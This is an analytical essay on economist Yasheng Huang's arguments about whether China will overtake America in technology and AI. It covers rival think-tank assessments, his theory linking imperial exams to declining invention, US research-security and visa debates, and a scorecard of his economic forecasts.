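# Yasheng Huang on Whether China Will Overtake America in Technology

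## Yasheng Huang and the argument over China's rise

Yasheng Huang is a Beijing-born American scholar of China's political economy. He holds a chair at the MIT Sloan School of Management, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he joined in 2003 after posts at the University of Michigan and Harvard Business School. MIT Sloan's *Yasheng Huang*, his faculty profile, lists 11 books in English and Chinese. Three of them carry most of his argument about China:

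- *Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics* (2008) traces China's early growth to private entrepreneurs in the countryside, and argues that a later turn to urban, state-led development undermined it.
- *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023) is a long history of how examinations, autocracy, stability and technology made China strong, and why they may yet weaken it.
- *Statism with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), a second edition of the 2008 book, extends the story to what Huang calls statism: the present system, in which the state directs the economy and politics comes before growth.

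In March 2025 Huang also became an honorary senior fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, where he works on the Chinese economy and technology.

Chang-Tai Hsieh, an economist at the University of Chicago, wrote in an endorsement of the 2026 book that most books on China either predict disaster or celebrate the "China model", and that Huang does neither. Endorsements are meant to praise, but this description of Huang is accurate. The argument over Chinese artificial intelligence has the same two sides.

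### Two accounts of Chinese AI

In August 2024, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published *How Innovative Is China in AI?* by Hodan Omaar. She concluded that it was only a matter of time before China caught up with the United States, and that it might well pull ahead. She expected American export controls on advanced chips to fail, and thought they had already pushed China to build up its own industry. Her evidence is a set of indicators covering research, patents, talent, infrastructure, money and the test scores of large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

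| Indicator in the ITIF report | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Publications on generative AI, 2023 | about 12,450 | about 12,030 |
| Places among the ten most-cited institutions in generative AI | 1 | 5 |
| Share of AI patents first filed at home and then also abroad | 4% | 32% |
| Origin of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2019 | 10% | 35% |
| Origin of the top 2% of AI researchers, 2022 | 26% | 28% |
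| Notable machine-learning models, 2023 | 15 | 61 |
| Best score on the SuperCLUE test, April 2024 | 73 | 79 |
| Best score on the SuperCLUE test, June 2024 | 77 | 81 |
| Investment in AI companies, 2014–2024 | $86 billion | $605 billion |

Most of the levels in that table favour the United States, but the trends favour China, and Omaar's conclusion extrapolates from them. Some of the trends are short. The SuperCLUE comparison covers two months, and the test measures understanding of Chinese, which gives Chinese developers an advantage. Omaar acknowledges much of this. She writes that American models were still ahead, that American patents were better, and that 17 of 20 Chinese language models in one study relied on chips from the American firm Nvidia. ITIF was less careful in its press release, which credited China with "cutting-edge models that exceed those of its global peers", a general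 claim that the report does not support.

Guo and Xu (2026), two economists at Stanford's Center on China's Economy and Institutions, take the opposite view in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. They accept that a party-state can produce an outstanding success by pouring resources into a chosen field. They count as examples the Soviet Sputnik satellite and DeepSeek, the Chinese start-up whose chatbot startled investors in early 2025. But they argue that an industrial revolution takes a long series of innovations that build on one another, which requires secure property, independent courts, risk-taking investors and customers with money to spend.

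Guo and Xu think others neglect the role of customers. High American wages give every employer a reason to automate, so companies buy new AI products, and the revenue funds further development. China has weak demand, idle factories and falling prices, and Guo and Xu argue that automation fixes none of these problems because they stem from the Communist Party's control of resources. They cite the gap in users as a symptom. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users, while China's leading models each had between 10 million and 150 million monthly users, mostly in China and often paying little or nothing.

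The economics here is stronger than the history. Guo and Xu state that no industrial revolution has begun outside advanced democratic capitalism. But there have only been a handful of industrial revolutions, and the early ones fit the rule badly. Only a small minority of men could vote in Britain in the 1780s, and imperial Germany led the world in chemicals without being a democracy. A rule based on so few cases can make Chinese technological leadership look unlikely, but it can't rule it out.

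### Three meanings of "overtake"

Omaar and the Stanford economists are partly answering different questions, because a country can overtake another in AI in at least three ways.

A country can lead in AI by having developers who build the most capable models. Models at or near the top at a given time are called frontier models. Some developers keep their models closed and sell access to them. Others publish their models' weights, which the news glossary *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know* (2026) defines as the billions of numerical parameters that represent a model's knowledge. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or adapt these open-weight models. The best open-weight model may still trail the best closed one, so a country can lead in open-weight models without leading at the frontier.

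A country can have the most compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. In practice this means advanced chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, and so does answering millions of users afterwards. A country short of chips may therefore produce an excellent model but struggle to run many experiments at once or serve customers abroad. Guo and Xu put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15.

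A country can also come out ahead by gaining the most economically from a technology, which depends heavily on diffusion, the technology's spread through an economy after its invention. Yang and Zhang (2026), professors of management science and law respectively, warn that America could build the most advanced models and still lose if the value goes to whoever installs AI cheaply across industry. Angela Zhang describes how this could happen in an essay summarised in *Overcapacity is China's biggest AI advantage* (2026), from the University of Hong Kong's Asia Global Institute. She argues that China makes too many electric cars, drones and industrial robots, which lowers their prices and leads Chinese buyers to adopt them quickly. Each machine then collects data that developers can use to train AI for physical tasks. Guo and Xu treat the same surplus capacity as a reason why China must fail.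 They and Zhang can't both be right about the net effect, though Zhang's mechanism could work for some years while the weak demand that worries Guo and Xu gets worse.

### Where Huang stands

Huang's own position comes down to five claims.

1. Private firms built China's growth. In the 2026 book Huang credits private entrepreneurship and gradual liberalisation, and rejects the popular explanations: infrastructure, state finance and a meritocratic autocracy.
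2. Innovation needs both scale, his word for uniformity and size, and scope, his word for variety. He told China Leadership Monitor (2023), a journal on Chinese politics, that China had both in the reform era, which he dates from 1978 to 2018. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent grew up on foreign venture capital and adapted Western business models, and Chinese scientists worked with foreign laboratories.
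3. Politics set the limits of economic reform. In the interview published by Mazzocco and Barocas (2024), in *China's Post-Reform Trajectory*, Huang describes a sequence. Zhao Ziyang, a reformist leader of the 1980s, tried to separate the party from the state and allowed some media freedom. The leadership reversed those reforms after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989. That left Deng Xiaoping's larger changes, term limits among them, with nothing to protect them from a later strong leader, and in 2018 China removed the presidential term limit.
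4. The state is now weakening the firms that it lives on. Semiconductor programmes and new cities need money, the private sector generates it, and the government has been cracking down on the private sector.
5. Growth left out too many households, above all rural ones. They buy too little of what China makes, and the surplus goes abroad.

He concludes from these that China's technical progress will slow unless its domestic policy changes substantially. He said this on a Financial Times podcast that MIT News quotes, but gave no date or rate there, which makes the prediction hard to test.

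Huang still recognizes China's technological strength. In 2018 he said the country was surging ahead in AI, and he now describes it as an "absolute-advantage economy", one that competes with America in AI, electric vehicles and electronics while competing with much poorer countries in textiles. He and Omaar largely agree about China's capabilities but disagree about the role of the state. ITIF reports that government venture funds put $184 billion into 9,623 AI firms between 2000 and 2023, often before private investors arrived. Many of those firms looked weak at the start but then grew faster than the ones private funds had picked. Huang, by contrast, told Mazzocco and Barocas that subsidies and government support now do Chinese companies more harm than good.

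The finding is awkward for Huang, but the two claims could both be true because they are about different companies. Huang was speaking of firms already competitive enough to sell to the world without help, while the venture funds backed young firms, some of them in inland provinces where private investors rarely put money. Omaar's other findings are close to Huang's own view. She finds that outside AI, the government's investment funds in general have had underwhelming results, and she explains the American lead mainly by how much of the research private companies do there. Every Chinese institution on her list of top AI publishers is a university or a state research body.

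Huang agrees more with Guo and Xu. He shares their diagnosis of weak demand and their distrust of state direction, and in 2018 he called China very dependent on the United States, Japan and South Korea for critical components, a weakness that bears directly on compute. But he doesn't share their sense that the outcome is fixed. Guo and Xu trace the trouble to the founding principle of the People's Republic, that the party leads everything. Huang thinks China had forty years of rapid growth and real scientific progress under the same party because it let in foreign capital and ideas, and that it could do so again. He told China Leadership Monitor that China's economic and business fundamentals are "excellent" and its political fundamentals "deeply problematic". On this view, China is constrained by a set of decisions, most of them recent, that could be reversed.

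### Scientists, students and visas

Huang criticizes Beijing, but he also opposes the American hawks on research security. James Risch, a Republican senator from Idaho, has put the hawks' case bluntly. In remarks reported by the American Institute of Physics, he said that every Chinese student in the United States is in effect "an agent of the Chinese Communist Party", willing or not, because officials question the students when they go home and can threaten the families of those who stay away.

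Huang had answered an earlier version of this argument in an interview with Knight (2018), in *China vs. the US*. He didn't deny that there were spies, but he called espionage a matter for law enforcement and compared shutting out Chinese students to banning human beings because some are criminals. He thought tighter immigration rules would hurt the United States more than China, since so much research at MIT depends on Chinese graduate students and professors.

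Huang makes the argument most fully in a report he wrote with seven MIT colleagues at the request of the university's president. In *University Engagement with China*, Lester, Tsai and colleagues (2022) recommend what they call selective engagement, with a case-by-case review of the risks. They say MIT should refuse research that might help a foreign government use advanced technology against the United States or abuse its own citizens. It should not work with China's defence universities or military institutes, or with companies that supply the Chinese armed forces or contribute to repression in Xinjiang. Its faculty should stay out of recruitment programmes designed to move technology to China.

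Outside those lines, the group wants research intended for publication to stay open and anyone the government has admitted to the country to be free to join any unclassified project that export controls allow. Its central argument is that America can attract some of the best Chinese scientists, while China cannot attract the best Americans. In 2019 students on temporary visas earned 41 per cent of American doctorates in science and engineering. China supplied more of these students than the next nine countries combined, and the great majority of the Chinese graduates stayed. The group contrasts this with the damage done by overreach. It had an example at MIT itself: federal prosecutors had charged Gang Chen, a professor of mechanical engineering, and then dropped the whole case in January 2022.

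Huang now co-chairs the committee that is putting the MIT report into practice. He is also a founding member and the president of the Asian American Scholar Forum, a non-profit organisation that defends open science and the rights of Asian American researchers. When Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025 that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, the Asian American Scholar Forum (2025) said that the policy endangered American leadership in science. Three weeks later it helped lead a protest letter from 64 organisations. The forum's statement quotes its executive director, Gisela Perez Kusakawa, rather than Huang, but it matches what he had said seven years earlier. Huang is also faculty director of MIT's China programme, according to MIT Center for International Studies' *Yasheng Huang*, so he has a stake in the issue.

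Huang's own history creates a difficulty for the case for openness. If foreign investors and laboratories helped Chinese technology to take off, then cutting those ties should slow it down, which is what the hawks want. Lester and colleagues concede that China has almost certainly gained more than America from joint research so far. The case for openness therefore has to rest on the people who come to America and stay, and on where they would go otherwise. The evidence on that point is suggestive. ITIF cites a fall in the share of graduates of Tsinghua, the leading Chinese university, who went on to study in the United States, from 11 per cent in 2018 to 3 per cent in 2021. The pandemic makes the fall harder to interpret, although the share going to Britain did not drop. From 2019 to 2022, the proportion of the world's top AI researchers working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Some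 of that rise would have happened anyway, as Chinese salaries and universities improved, but a ban on Chinese students would add to it.

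## The historical evidence: exams, uniformity and invention

Huang's doubts about present-day China rest on an argument about imperial China, which he set out in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*. EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology, and exams come first because Huang thinks they explain the other three. He argues that the civil service exam, founded in the sixth century, made Chinese autocracy unusually strong and stable and, over several centuries, made China less inventive.

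The argument also answers the Needham question, named after Joseph Needham, a Cambridge biochemist who became a historian of China. Needham documented how far Chinese technology had once led Europe's, and in 1969 he asked why modern science and the Industrial Revolution nevertheless arose in Europe. He blamed Chinese bureaucracy and feudalism. *New Perspectives on Chinese History*, a review essay, notes that critics can easily dismiss this answer as teleological because it treats Europe's path as the natural one. Huang finds the usual answers too vague to check and wants numbers instead.

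### Scale and scope

Huang gave examples of scale and scope to Kaiser Kuo, host of the Sinica podcast, in The China Project's *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (2023). A factory has scale when it makes a million identical nails, and so does a government that applies one policy or one curriculum to a whole country. Scope can be a range of opinions, ethnicities, ideologies or values. Scale and scope tend to crowd each other out. He thinks imperial China had too little scope to develop its economy, while the United States has too little scale to agree on masks in a pandemic or to run good basic schools.

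Huang's pairing of size and variety comes from the economics of borders. Alisa Santikarn, reporting on a talk Huang gave in Cambridge, traces it to *The Size of Nations* (2003) by Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore. They argue that a large country can spread the cost of an army or a court system over more taxpayers, but must also govern people who want different things. The best size balances the savings against the difficulty of governing. Huang keeps this trade-off, but while Alesina and Spolaore treat variety as a drawback of being large, he also sees it as a source of new ideas. In his account, a ruler who suppresses variety makes the country easier to govern but less inventive.

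His example of the balance is the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The government supplied the money and organisation, but the project also needed quarrelsome physicists, some of whom were in America only because Hitler had driven them out of Europe.

The theory is imprecise in places. "Scale" covers both size and sameness, although India and the United States are enormous without being uniform. Huang also has no way of measuring the right balance, so anyone can call a success well balanced after the fact. He admitted to Kuo that finding the balance takes some guesswork. The theory's claim about timing is easier to test. If the exams made China uniform, and uniformity stifles invention, then invention should have fallen after the exams began.

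### How the keju worked

The examination, called the keju, ran from 587 to 1905. Earlier dynasties also examined candidates, but irregularly, often by interview, and usually after somebody had recommended them. The Sui dynasty, which reunified China in 589 after more than three centuries of division, held regular exams and let many more men sit them without a patron. Later rulers widened access further. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in the fourteenth century, paid for about 2,300 preparatory schools in a country of about 2,400 administrative units.

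Huang discussed China's imperial exams with Steve Hsu, a physicist who hosts the podcast Manifold. Candidates memorised Confucian classics totalling 300,000 to 400,000 characters. In the early rounds they filled in missing words, then interpreted passages as the official curriculum prescribed. Those who passed wrote essays on policy, with the emperor as their examiner. Under the Ming, four or five million candidates might start and 300 or 400 might reach the last round. Examiners did not see names, and hired clerks recopied the scripts so that nobody could recognise a candidate's handwriting.

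The exam's fairness matters to the argument because a poor family would take a son out of the fields for years of study only if it believed he had a chance. Many families believed this, so the exam spread literacy and one doctrine far beyond the few who passed. Huang told China Leadership Monitor that the exam also trained people in "not asking probing questions" about what they learned.

The exam system also left the state with few rivals. Talented men who might have gone into commerce or independent scholarship prepared for office instead, and China never developed guilds, universities or an organised church that could stand up to an emperor. In ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, Huang described his statistical work on the exams with Clair Yang of the University of Washington. Family background had no visible effect on scores in the anonymous rounds, but men from wealthy families did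 worse in the final round, where the emperor knew who the candidates were. The study measures wealth by the number of wives and concubines, which Huang defends as the best measure the records offer. Huang and Yang think emperors were keeping people with independent means away from the court. They also find that coups became much rarer once the exam system, the keju, existed.

In *Yasheng Huang on the Development of the Chinese State* (Conversations with Tyler, 2023), Tyler Cowen, an economist who admires the book, asked Huang why civil society didn't develop anyway, since the exams might take some clever people but left plenty of others. Huang replied that the people who failed had wanted the same career and absorbed the same norms, and that the exam drew in precisely those most likely to start a new religion or a new way of thinking. He said he hadn't quite made the second point in the book.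 That point is plausible, but it is an assumption about where new ideas come from, and the exam statistics don't test it.

Kuo wondered whether Huang had reversed cause and effect. The North China Plain is vast and fertile, with few natural barriers, so it may have favoured a single large state, which then needed something like the keju to run it. Huang answers that size alone doesn't make a country uniform, since India is large and highly varied. The historian Ping-ti Ho credited the durability of Chinese autocracy to farming. According to Lawfare's *A Civilization of Exams*, Huang replies that agriculture and geography hardly changed while autocracy broke down and recovered.

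Reviewers have liked this part of the book best, and it is easier to defend than the claim about invention. The political scientist Minxin Pei, reviewing *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* for the *China Quarterly* in 2024, called the argument an "original and provocative theory" of why autocracy lasted, and contrasted its focus on one institution with earlier work on political culture. Scott Moore, in the *Journal of Asian Studies*, found the book "daring and absorbing".

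### Counting ten thousand inventions

Huang built his database of Chinese inventions with researchers at Tsinghua University. He raised the money privately after science funders in both China and the United States turned him down. His curriculum vitae lists $200,000 from donors in China. About 40 research assistants spent six years digitising material historians had already compiled, chiefly Needham's 27 volumes and a history of science and technology from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The database contains 10,350 inventions from between the fifth century BC and the nineteenth century AD, according to the lecture summary in *The Rise and Fall of the EAST* (Jesus College, Cambridge, 2023).

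The team accepted Needham's judgment of what counted as an invention. Huang told Kuo that he had no independent way to second-guess Needham. Each entry counts as one invention, whatever its importance. Huang divides the number of inventions in a dynasty by its population to get inventions per million people, which he calls the Chinese Dynasty Inventiveness index.

The index is highest in what he calls the Han-Sui interregnum, the period of rival kingdoms between about 220 and 580. SCCEI's *Lessons of History* (2023), a Stanford summary of another of his lectures, divides the record into a peak from the fourth century BC to the sixth century AD, a first decline from then until the thirteenth century, and a second decline into the twentieth. Historians usually date China's technological decline to the sixteenth or seventeenth century, about a thousand years later than Huang does.

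Huang told Hsu that the Tang dynasty (618–907) and the Song dynasty (960–1279) score about a quarter to a third below the period before the sixth century. Historians generally treat these two dynasties as the high point of Chinese technology.

The index measures inventions per head, so it can fall while the total number of inventions rises. The Song ruled roughly 100 million people around 1100, against about 60 million under the Han dynasty a thousand years before. If the index fell by a quarter to a third while the population grew by two-thirds, total inventions rose by 11 to 25 per cent. Inventions per head is a reasonable measure of how well a society draws ideas out of its people, but the total matters more for technological progress because a whole country can use one compass design.

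Another weakness, raised by members of Huang's Cambridge audience, is the population data in the denominator. A census in the year 280 counted only about 16 million people, largely because weak governments could not register households that sheltered under powerful landlords. Huang uses historians' estimates, which try to correct for this. If those estimates are still too low, they inflate the index in the period where he finds the peak. The length of each period may also affect the index, since Lawfare's description of the formula mentions population but not years. If the formula does not adjust for years, a people inventing at a steady rate would score 20 per cent lower in the 289 years of the Tang than in the 360 years of the interregnum, which is a good part of the gap Huang reports.

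### Surviving records and great inventions

The next worry is that the database reflects which evidence has survived. Needham's series relies on old texts and archaeology. Inference's *On Science and Civilisation in China* describes how the volume on food drew on ancient compendia, medical writings and engravings from tombs. Losses of such sources should mostly affect the early centuries, because printing spread under the Song and far more writing survives from then on. This bias should make later dynasties look more inventive. Huang finds the opposite, which counts in his favour.

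Another bias could work against Huang. Needham was keen to establish what the Chinese had done first. Histories written with that aim record the first crossbow and the first seismograph, but may leave out later improvements to the loom. Early periods also had more firsts available. The database therefore can't easily distinguish a society that has stopped inventing from one that is refining what it has.

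Debin Ma, an economic historian at Oxford, made the bluntest criticism in the Taipei Times (2024). He called the database a mix of disparate inventions with shifting definitions, and thought Huang's sweeping conclusion would leave some historians "gasping for air". Huang generally replies to critics that they have no data of their own. That is a fair complaint about how they conduct the debate, but his database could still be unreliable even if nobody has a better one.

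Huang has a better reply to the objection that inventions differ in importance. He credits the Song with gunpowder, printing and the compass, although the first two are older. A printed Buddhist text survives from 868, under the Tang, and recipes for gunpowder date from the same century. Whichever dynasty gets the credit, counting each as one invention among thousands looks absurd. So his team listed about 100 major inventions from other historians' work and multiplied each by 50, or by 100. The overall pattern held, and the interregnum still ranked highest. This is quite a severe test, because those hundred items make up about a third of the total count at a weight of 50 and half at a weight of 100. The result still depends on which inventions went on the list, and Huang conceded to ChinaTalk that the Song "does present a challenge" to his thesis.

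His other defence is weaker. He told Hsu that weighting inventions equally is right because the question is why China had no industrial revolution, and in that sense none of its inventions had much economic value. He admitted this was an extreme way to put it. But if it were true, a fall in the number of inventions would do little to explain why China failed to industrialise.

### Was it the exams?

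If the decline after the sixth century is real, either the exams or reunification could have caused it, because the Sui founded the exams and reunified the country within a few years of each other. Huang's periods allow a rough check, because unity and the exams did not always go together.

| Period | One empire? | Keju? | Invention in Huang's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han, 202 BC–AD 220 | Yes | No | Within the peak era |
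| Han-Sui interregnum, 220–580 | No | No | The highest of all |
| Tang, 618–907 | Yes | Yes, fairly broad | A quarter to a third below the early level |
| Five Dynasties, 907–960 | No | Yes | No revival |
| Song, 960–1279 | Mostly | Yes, narrowing | A quarter to a third below the early level |
| Yuan, 1279–1368 | Yes | Suspended, then restored | Within the second decline |
| Ming and Qing, 1368–1912 | Yes | Yes, one strict doctrine | Falling towards zero |

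The Han and the Five Dynasties support Huang's argument. Under the Han, a united empire without the keju stayed inventive, and when China broke up again in the tenth century with the keju in place, invention did not recover. He and Kuo agreed, though, that the Five Dynasties lasted too briefly to prove much. The Yuan fits his argument less well. The Mongol rulers suspended the exams, and for a time after restoring them recruited only lower officials through them, yet invention did not revive. The destruction caused by the conquest may explain this. Huang also stresses that the Mongols narrowed the curriculum when they restored the exams.

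Kuo suggested war as another explanation, since the inventive periods were also violent. Huang accepts the correlation but argues that war creates a demand for weapons without supplying the ideas. He plans to separate military from civilian inventions. If the interregnum also leads in civilian inventions, war can't be the full explanation.

The Tang dynasty fits the theory less well than the table suggests. It was rich, cosmopolitan and well governed, and it had the exams. Huang explains this by saying that the early keju was still broad. Research Features' *Enduring influence of EAST on Chinese society* reports his view that the Tang found the right mixture of scale and scope, with foreign trade and several schools of thought alongside a competent bureaucracy. This describes the Tang well but raises two difficulties. If the exams were still open and mild, it is hard to see how they had already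 cut invention by a quarter or more. And the dynasty with the best balance scores lower on invention than the chaotic period before it, which had very little scale. On Huang's own figures, invention was associated with variety, so the case for balance has to rest on other things, such as order and prosperity.

Huang acknowledged to Hsu that this was "not a statistical causal analysis", and said that by "keju" he meant the exams together with the loss of political and economic competition that followed. This wider definition makes his claim more believable but harder to distinguish from the claim that empire was to blame. He singles out the exams because he thinks a permanent decline needs a permanent cause, but political unity, despite interruptions, was nearly as permanent. His evidence is essentially one large before-and-after comparison. Korea and Vietnam had their own exams, which Huang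 says were looser than China's, and Japan abandoned its version in the Middle Ages. Comparable counts of inventions for those countries would make a much better test.

Huang was still working on the problem in September 2025, when the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025) announced a talk on his next book. By then the team had two datasets and claimed that the keju "played an important role" in the initial decline.

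### Justin Yifu Lin's version

The economist Justin Yifu Lin had blamed the same exams in 1995, but he proposed a different mechanism and a different date. In his account, premodern inventions came from farmers and craftsmen who stumbled on improvements while working. A large population meant more trials and so more discoveries, which gave China its early lead. From the seventeenth century on, invention in Europe came to depend on mathematics and controlled experiments. China's most talented men had little reason to learn either, because government office brought the greatest rewards and its entrance exams tested the classics.

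Lin's theory does not depend on a decline in the sixth century. In his account, the exams could do little harm to technology while craftsmen were the ones inventing, but a great deal once invention depended on science. If Huang's early drop is real, Lin's theory doesn't explain it. But Lin's point about craftsmen is a problem for Huang too, since a potter who never studied Confucius had no obvious reason to stop experimenting. Huang's partial answer, which he gave to Kuo, is that a substantial share of the recorded inventors were on the government payroll, where the exams could affect them. For the centuries when Europe pulled ahead, Lin's explanation is simpler and depends less on the data.

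Ma's criticism of Huang's Qing history would, if correct, strengthen Huang's case about invention. Huang thinks the keju decayed under the Qing as the state sold degrees. Ma replies that the Qing had tuned it almost to perfection as a tool of control, and that the sales became rampant only during the Taiping Rebellion, a mid-nineteenth-century civil war. If Ma is right, the tightest exams would coincide with the lowest scores for invention.

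### Borrowing variety from abroad

Huang extends the argument to the present by claiming that openness lets a uniform country benefit from variety elsewhere. A researcher who moves from Tsinghua to MIT gains MIT's academic freedom, and China gets some of the benefit without granting that freedom at home. China sent students to America before the two countries had restored diplomatic relations, and signed a scientific agreement with France before it had a law on joint ventures. Its technology start-ups used Hong Kong's courts and finance in a similar way. Alesina and Spolaore make a comparable argument about free trade, which they say lets a small country benefit from a large market.

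The idea has some support in the history, because much of the variety of the interregnum was foreign. Buddhism, Confucianism's strongest competitor, came from India. But no imperial dynasty could draw on anything like modern science, with its published papers and tens of thousands of students abroad. The modern college entrance exam also differs from the keju. It tests mathematics, physics and chemistry as well as political doctrine, so it pushes talent towards the subjects that Lin thought the keju had drawn it away from. Hsu raised this with Huang and added that China still has a lively market economy. Huang answered that he was predicting decline, not collapse. With less foreign collaboration, he said, China would still innovate, but at higher cost and in fewer fields.

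Kuo asked whether China might already have absorbed enough to keep going for some time. Huang replied that he doesn't see how any country could manage alone in semiconductors. That is a reasonable argument about chips, but it is unrelated to the invention counts. By Huang's account, the decline after the sixth century took a few hundred years. Even if he is right about its cause, a process that slow can't show whether the tightening he dates from 2018 will hold back Chinese technology in ten years or in a hundred.

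## His forecasts and the economic data behind them

Huang has been making forecasts about China for more than twenty years, but he seldom gives a date or a number. Most of his forecasts can be judged only on direction, and some depend on events that haven't happened yet.

| Date and subject | What Huang said | Deadline or condition | What has happened since | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2003, growth | India might catch up with China and even overtake it | None | The gap in size has widened, though India now grows faster | Wrong so far |
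| 2017, politics | Strongman rule is returning | None | China dropped the presidential term limit in 2018 | Right |
| 2017, growth | State capitalism has had its best years; turbulence may follow | None | Growth slowed and the property market slumped | Right in direction, too vague to score further |
| 2018, innovation | China will advance in quantum computing and perhaps microchips | Large sums of capital and political backing | Strong in quantum computing, improving but behind in chips | Right |
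| 2018, growth | China is losing more from the trade war than America | None | Growth slowed in both countries, and Chinese exports later surged | Unproven |
| 2018, politics | Only much slower growth would change how the state treats private firms | A large slowdown | A crackdown, then an effort to win the firms back | Mixed |
| 2023, politics | Succession is the surest source of future instability | The next change of leader | Xi Jinping remains in power | Open |
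| May 2024, growth | Subsidies now do Chinese firms more harm than good | None | Firms gained market share but fell into price wars | Mixed |
| January 2026, growth | Exports and property can no longer absorb China's surplus production | None | Exports grew by nearly a fifth in a year | Half wrong so far |
| March 2026, growth | The economy will become more lopsided and trade tension will rise | Unless workers earn more | Exports rose while the growth target fell | Early signs fit |
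| November 2026, growth and AI | Chinese manufacturing and AI could together cause huge new imbalances | None | Too recent | Open |

### Growth forecasts, 2003 to 2018

In "Can India Overtake China?", published in Foreign Policy in 2003, Huang and Tarun Khanna of Harvard Business School argued that China relied on foreign investors because the state had held back Chinese private firms. India, they wrote, had attracted little foreign money but had produced companies, such as the software firm Infosys, that could compete anywhere. They thought this might let India catch up and perhaps pull ahead. India has instead fallen further behind. China's economy was a little under three times the size of India's in 2003 and nearly five times in 2024. India has grown faster than China every year since 2021, but with a lead of two percentage points a year, it would need about 80 years to close a fivefold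 gap.

Huang defends this kind of comparison in his 2026 book, *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*. He says it is a mistake to compare 8 per cent growth in China with 5 per cent in India and name a winner. He thinks the fair test is how much of its own potential each country has fulfilled. This is a sensible way to judge policy, but nobody can observe potential directly, and forecasting whether one country will overtake another requires comparing their sizes.

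Huang's forecasts were more accurate in a lecture at Columbia University in early 2017. According to Columbia Business School's *Capitalism Loses Ground in China* (2017), he said state capitalism "has had a good run" and that China was going back towards Mao's model. About a year later, China abolished its presidential term limit. Huang also feared economic turbulence, because China produced far more than it consumed and had relied on foreign buyers for the rest. He thought Chinese officials were wasting money on grand government buildings, which raise GDP in the year they are built but add nothing to income afterwards.

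The property slump that began in 2021 fits that warning. Official growth fell from 6.9 per cent in 2017 to 5.0 per cent in 2024. Duesterberg, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative American think tank, notes that the target for 2026 is below 5 per cent, the lowest in 35 years. Still, nearly everyone expected some slowdown as China grew richer and older. In August 2017 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast average growth of 6.4 per cent for 2017 to 2021. The official average was about 6 per cent, despite the pandemic, so those who were pessimistic in 2017 deserve only slightly more credit than the IMF.

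In the 2018 interview with Knight, Huang said that if he had to choose, China was losing more from the trade war. He reasoned that tariffs would cool an overheating American economy but further weaken a Chinese economy that was already slowing. Growth slowed by roughly similar amounts in both countries in 2019. China's trade surplus has risen sharply since 2022, reaching $1.2 trillion in 2025. The growth figures don't show that the tariffs cost China more than they cost America, though that may well be true.

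He also told Knight that the state was naturally disinclined to support private firms and that only a substantial fall in growth would change this. Growth did fall, and Beijing, after cracking down on private companies in 2020 and 2021, later tried to win them back. That is half of what he predicted, but Beijing has not drawn the clear line between government and business that he had in mind.

### Innovation and succession

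Huang's forecasts for China's technology have been more favourable than his forecasts for its growth. He told Knight that China had moved quickly in AI and the life sciences because the government wanted these technologies for its own purposes and researchers faced few privacy complaints or regulatory limits. He expected the same in any field that needed a lot of capital and suited the state's aims, naming quantum computing and "maybe even microchips". Chinese laboratories have since built some of the world's leading quantum machines. The chipmaker SMIC has produced 7-nanometre chips without the most advanced lithography equipment, though it remains well behind the Taiwanese leader, TSMC.

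This was a good forecast, but it complicates Huang's larger claim that China's technical progress will slow without political change. If the state can push chosen fields forward with money, Chinese success in those fields isn't evidence against his claim, but the claim must then apply mainly to other fields. He hasn't said which fields belong in which group.

Huang added a political risk in his 2023 book and explains it in ChinaTalk's *Why China Stopped Liberalizing*. A dictator who names an heir creates a rival, so he puts off the choice, often until he is too old or ill to make it well. Mao picked Hua Guofeng when he was near death, and Hua promptly arrested Mao's radical allies. Huang calls this "Tullock's Curse", after the economist Gordon Tullock. China avoided it for three successions under term limits but may now face it again. He says the timing depends largely on the leader's health,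 but this will be one of his easier forecasts to check once power changes hands.

Huang thinks that the party worries about a Soviet-style collapse but that it prescribes the political and economic control of the Brezhnev years, when the Soviet economy stagnated. He told ChinaTalk that he was pessimistic about China "under the current policy model".

### Why Huang thinks politics drove growth

Huang makes the economic case for that pessimism in *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*. To show that politics drove growth, he has to explain why millions of farmers started businesses around 1980, when China had no independent courts and had recently been jailing capitalists.

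His answer is what he calls directional liberalism, the idea that people respond more to which way politics is moving than to how free it is. China's score in Polity IV, a database that rates governments from −10 for the most autocratic to 10 for the most democratic, rose only from −8 in 1976 to −7 in 1980. But a farmer thinking of opening a workshop compared China with what it had been during the Cultural Revolution, when a private business could land her in prison, rather than with Britain. Deng Xiaoping's return to power reassured her because everybody knew Mao had purged him twice.

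Huang then tries to show that private firms drove the resulting boom. Many Western economists believed that local governments owned China's township and village enterprises, the rural firms that led growth in the 1980s. Huang argues that the Chinese term described where a firm was, not who owned it. In Ministry of Agriculture data for 1985, more than 10 million of the 12 million such firms were private. Private firms could also borrow from rural cooperative foundations, informal savings and lending bodies that operated in 38 per cent of rural townships by 1990.

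After the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, leaders from Shanghai took over and moved money towards cities, infrastructure and large state firms. Huang's main evidence of the reversal is about credit and investment:

- In household surveys, about 34 per cent of rural families reported having a loan in 1986. By 2002 the figure was 10 per cent.
- Rural private investment made up 19.2 per cent of China's fixed investment in the 1980s, 9.5 per cent from 1993 to 2001 and 5.5 per cent from 2002 to 2005.
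- Having a party member or official in the family made no difference to getting a loan in the 1980s. It did in the 1990s.
- The central bank declared the rural cooperative foundations illegal in 1998.

Local governments also took farmland cheaply and auctioned it to developers at market prices. Rural migrants worked in the cities but kept a rural household registration, or hukou, which denied them many urban services. Huang concludes that this made rural China "a nation of laborers, not of mass consumers". GDP kept rising, but rural households received an average of only $53 a head from assets in 2019. According to IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, household consumption is still below 40 per cent of Chinese GDP, compared with an average of 54 per cent in rich countries.

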